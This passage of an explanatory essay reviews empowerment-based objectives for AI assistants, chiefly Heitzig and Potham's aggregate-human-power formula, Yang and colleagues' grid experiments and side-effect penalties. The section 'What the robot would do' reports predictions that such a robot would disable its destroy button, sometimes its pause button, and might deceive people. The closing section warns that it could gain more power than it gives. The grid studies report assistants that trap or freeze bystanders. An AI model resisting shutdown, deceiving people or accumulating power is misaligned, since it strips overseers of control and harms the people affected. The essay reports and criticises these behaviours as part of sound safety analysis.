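In 2025 Heitzig and Potham called the logarithm in the second row a somewhat arbitrary choice. They now derive it from the axiom that if a person plays two unrelated games at once, their power in the combined game should be the sum of their power in each.

They choose $\zeta = 2$ for symmetry. Someone who can pick freely among $k$ outcomes has a power of $\log_2 k$. If chance picks the outcome instead, setting $\zeta = 2$ makes their power $-\log_2 k$. It is hard to see why this symmetry should change how a robot treats people.

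The axioms also contain moral decisions. One requires that adding an all-powerful person to the population leave $P$ unchanged, so the robot attends to people who lack power. Under another, moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one is an improvement. Someone who rejects these conditions has no reason to accept the formula.

The size of $\xi$ determines how heavily one person's loss weighs against others' gains. Suppose everyone has 1 bit and an action would take away one person's bit. With $\xi = 1$, no gain to one other person can make up for this, but large enough gains to two others can. In general, the loss outweighs any gains to $2^\xi - 1$ others. To protect one person's last bit against gains to everybody else alive, a designer would need a $\xi$ of about 33. Heitzig and Potham accept that their aversion to inequality may look extreme, and defend it by appealing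 to minimal individual rights.

### What the robot would do

One attractive prediction is that this robot would limit the number of options it offers, because people choose badly from long menus. A robot that maximised channel capacity would offer as many as possible. If a person chooses according to the noisy formula used for Ann's walks, with $\beta = 3$, the best number of options is about 19, which gives the person 2.4 bits of power. With 100 options, they would pick the wrong one so often that their power would fall to 1.5 bits.

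The robot also asks for confirmation. Suppose a person gives the wrong order 10 per cent of the time and $\gamma$ is 0.99. Obeying immediately gives a capability of 0.89. Asking once raises it to 0.964, while asking twice gives slightly less, 0.958, because of the delay and the extra chances for error, so the robot asks once. It also has a reason to make binding promises about its behaviour, since people can plan better when they know what it will do.

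Other predictions are more troubling. In a simple model with a pause button and a destroy button, the robot usually leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because its destruction would permanently end its help. If people depend on the robot heavily or pause it often, it disables the pause button too. The robot might also deceive people about how others will behave, if false beliefs helped them coordinate.

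Heitzig and Potham reply that these effects occur only when they raise aggregate human power as the formula measures it, so it isn't clear that they are undesirable. But people are most likely to want to destroy the robot when its measurements are wrong, and then its reason for disabling the button would be wrong too. Heitzig and Potham suggest some adjustments, such as making the robot assume that it may break down or begin working against people, which should discourage it from making people dependent on it. They also suggest penalizing it for letting people hold false beliefs about one another.

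### Are options enough?

Franzmeyer and colleagues found a case in which keeping the leader's options open hurt it. They put the apple at the end of a dead-end corridor, which the leader could reach without help. Some helpers that looked only a short way ahead blocked the entrance, because few states are reachable from inside a dead end. Helpers that looked further ahead left it clear. Du and colleagues' method blocked the corridor at two of the three horizons tested, and at the third it failed to open the door in the earlier task. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect the cause was the method's rough substitute for empowerment, which in practice also counted the helper's own movements.

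The objection about the retired man who gets a bus pass and stays at home depends on what welfare is. Someone who thinks having real opportunities is part of a good life can say the pass benefited him. Heitzig and Potham take this view from Amartya Sen's work on capabilities. The dead end is harder to defend, because the helper took away the one option the leader wanted.

Options can also harm the person who has them. Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to supply something dangerous only if it believes the person will most probably not use it for self-harm, since an injury would reduce the person's later power. Their argument for this is informal.

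They answer the general objection with a compromise: the robot could start by counting all possible goals equally and gradually give more weight to those the person seems to have. Du and colleagues also suggest combining goal inference with empowerment. Relying more on inferred goals can make the robot more useful to a person with unusual wishes, but it also exposes the robot to more of the mistakes that empowerment was meant to avoid.

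### Who writes the list of goals?

A robot that counts attainable goals needs a list of them, and what it does depends on how somebody divides up that list. Suppose the robot has time to repair either Ann's kettle, so she can have tea, or her telephone, so she can talk to her daughter. If having tea and talking to her daughter each count as one goal, both repairs give her $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits and the robot is indifferent. If the list instead counts tea in each of her eight mugs as a separate goal, the kettle gives her 3 bits and the telephone still gives her 0, so the robot repairs the kettle.

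Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the list of goals from what language models have learned about human goals in general, so that the robot needn't collect data about each person's possible goals. They acknowledge that the way goals are divided up can distort the result. They consider making every possible state of the world a goal, so that nobody has to write a separate list, but then the level of detail in the robot's model can distort the result in the same way. A model that records the colour of mugs and not the content of conversations would favour the kettle again. They list both the model's level of detail and the choice of goals as things that could go wrong.

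*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which studies agents that maximise their own empowerment, involved a similar judgement in a computer game. The empowerment measure covered only the agent's control over the items it carries. If the measure had included health and hunger, the agent could have gained empowerment from a skill that made it ill.

$P$ also depends on who is on the list of people. If Ann has 3 bits and Bo has 1, $P$ is 0.68. If Bo dies and drops out of the sum, $P$ rises to 3. Keeping the dead on the list with no power, as Hibbard proposed for happiness, would remove the incentive to let Bo die. The list also needs a rule for births. Adding a child at birth lowers $P$, but if the list had included the unborn child from the start with no power, the birth would raise $P$. Heitzig and Potham expect questions about population ethics, and about who counts as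 human, to arise when the robot's actions affect very many people.

### A model of what everyone would do

To calculate $C_g$ for Ann, the robot has to predict what she would do if she had goal $g$, even if she has never had that goal. It doesn't need to find her reward function, but it still needs what Mindermann and Armstrong call her planner, which can't be determined from her past behaviour without further assumptions.

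Heitzig and Potham propose a model in which people act partly from habit and social norms and partly by choosing noisily among better and worse actions. They suggest the robot might estimate how noisily a person chooses by observing them. If the robot infers habits and norms from what most people do, the model will be least accurate for people who live differently.

Errors in the model can also make the robot overestimate how much it helps. If it assumes that the retired man can read a complicated timetable, it will conclude that it has enabled him to travel around the city when he can't find the right bus. Heitzig and Potham call this "wishful thinking" and want independent researchers to look for such failures. A separate problem is the assumption that one bit of power matters equally to everyone, which is another comparison between people that no behaviour could confirm.

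### Empowering one person at another's expense

A helper that empowers only its user can take options away from people nearby. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes. Each grid contained a user, a bystander and an assistant that learned to help the user, either by raising the user's effective empowerment or by inferring the user's goal. The researchers compared the bystander's effective empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. For each type of assistant, the table shows the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

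| What the assistant can do | Assistant raises the user's empowerment | Assistant infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants harmed bystanders in several ways. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another left a bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. The assistant that inferred goals repeatedly froze the bystander when it was able to. Yang and colleagues think it treated the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal. The assistant that raised empowerment already assumed the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to stop them.

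These rates come from cramped grids, simulated people and a measure that looks only three steps ahead. They also depend on the comparison with a random assistant, which may open paths by accident. We can't use them to estimate how often a real assistant would harm bystanders, but they show that an assistant can harm them without hostile intent. Empowerment did better than goal inference in every row, although the difference was statistically clear only in the last two.

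One remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where helping only the user had disempowered the bystander. The new reward raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. The researchers say there is no objectively correct way to weight the two people. They add that with many bystanders, the assistant would need to know what each one can do.

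Heitzig and Potham's $P$ is one way to set the weights. When $\xi = 1$, if the user has 3 bits of power and the bystander has 1, a tiny increase in the bystander's power counts four times as much as the same increase in the user's. This should make the assistant less willing to leave someone trapped in a corner, but the assistant would not learn from $P$ what every bystander can do.

### Penalties on side effects

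Another approach is to give an agent an ordinary task and subtract a penalty from its reward for changing what is possible afterwards. Relative reachability, developed by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, penalises an agent for making states harder to reach than they would have been under a baseline such as doing nothing. Attainable utility preservation, proposed by Alexander Turner and colleagues, penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals. The first method would penalise a cleaning robot for smashing a vase because no later action could restore it, and the second would do so if one of the other goals involved the vase.

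Neither method requires a model of what people want or how they behave, which makes them much easier to apply than $P$. But they measure possibilities from the agent's point of view. Suppose an assistant carries a bystander from room to room on a timetable the assistant sets. Every room remains reachable, so a penalty on lost reachability would be zero, even though the bystander no longer decides where to go. Yang and colleagues' measure would detect the loss because it tracks how much the bystander's own actions matter. Penalties also give an agent no reason to improve anybody's life, since it could usually avoid them entirely by doing nothing.

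Heitzig and Potham mention a way to combine the approaches. The robot would assist its user in the ordinary way, for example through an assistance game, but could take only actions that are not expected to reduce aggregate human power in the long run. $P$ would then be a limit on the robot's behaviour instead of its goal. The robot would have less reason to seek control over events to empower people, though it would still need the lists and models that $P$ requires.

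### How much has been tested?

Tests with real people have gone no further than games such as the spacecraft landing. The predictions about Heitzig and Potham's robot come from proofs and informal arguments about very small situations, several of which involve only one person. In their 2026 paper, they leave large-scale estimation and experiments to a companion paper, which they still describe as future work. Until somebody runs those experiments, we can't tell whether the robot would be useful to a group of people, or even treat two people fairly in a grid like those Yang and colleagues used.

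Computing empowerment has become more practical in worlds larger than grids with a few boxes. Ji and colleagues estimate it by the number of distinct skills an agent can carry out from a given state. The agent learns these skills, then learns to move towards states from which many of them work. In Crafter, a survival game in the style of Minecraft, agents rewarded only with this estimate made tools and built houses at night, when enemies appear.

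However, these agents estimated their own empowerment by trying things out thousands of times. A robot can't make Ann attempt every goal she might have to see which ones she would attain. It has to predict the results, so its estimate is only as accurate as its predictions. The Crafter agents also gathered resources and changed their surroundings to gain control for themselves. An agent that empowers people may need resources too, and Heitzig and Potham warn that their robot could gain more power than it gives, for instance by making discoveries that only it can understand.
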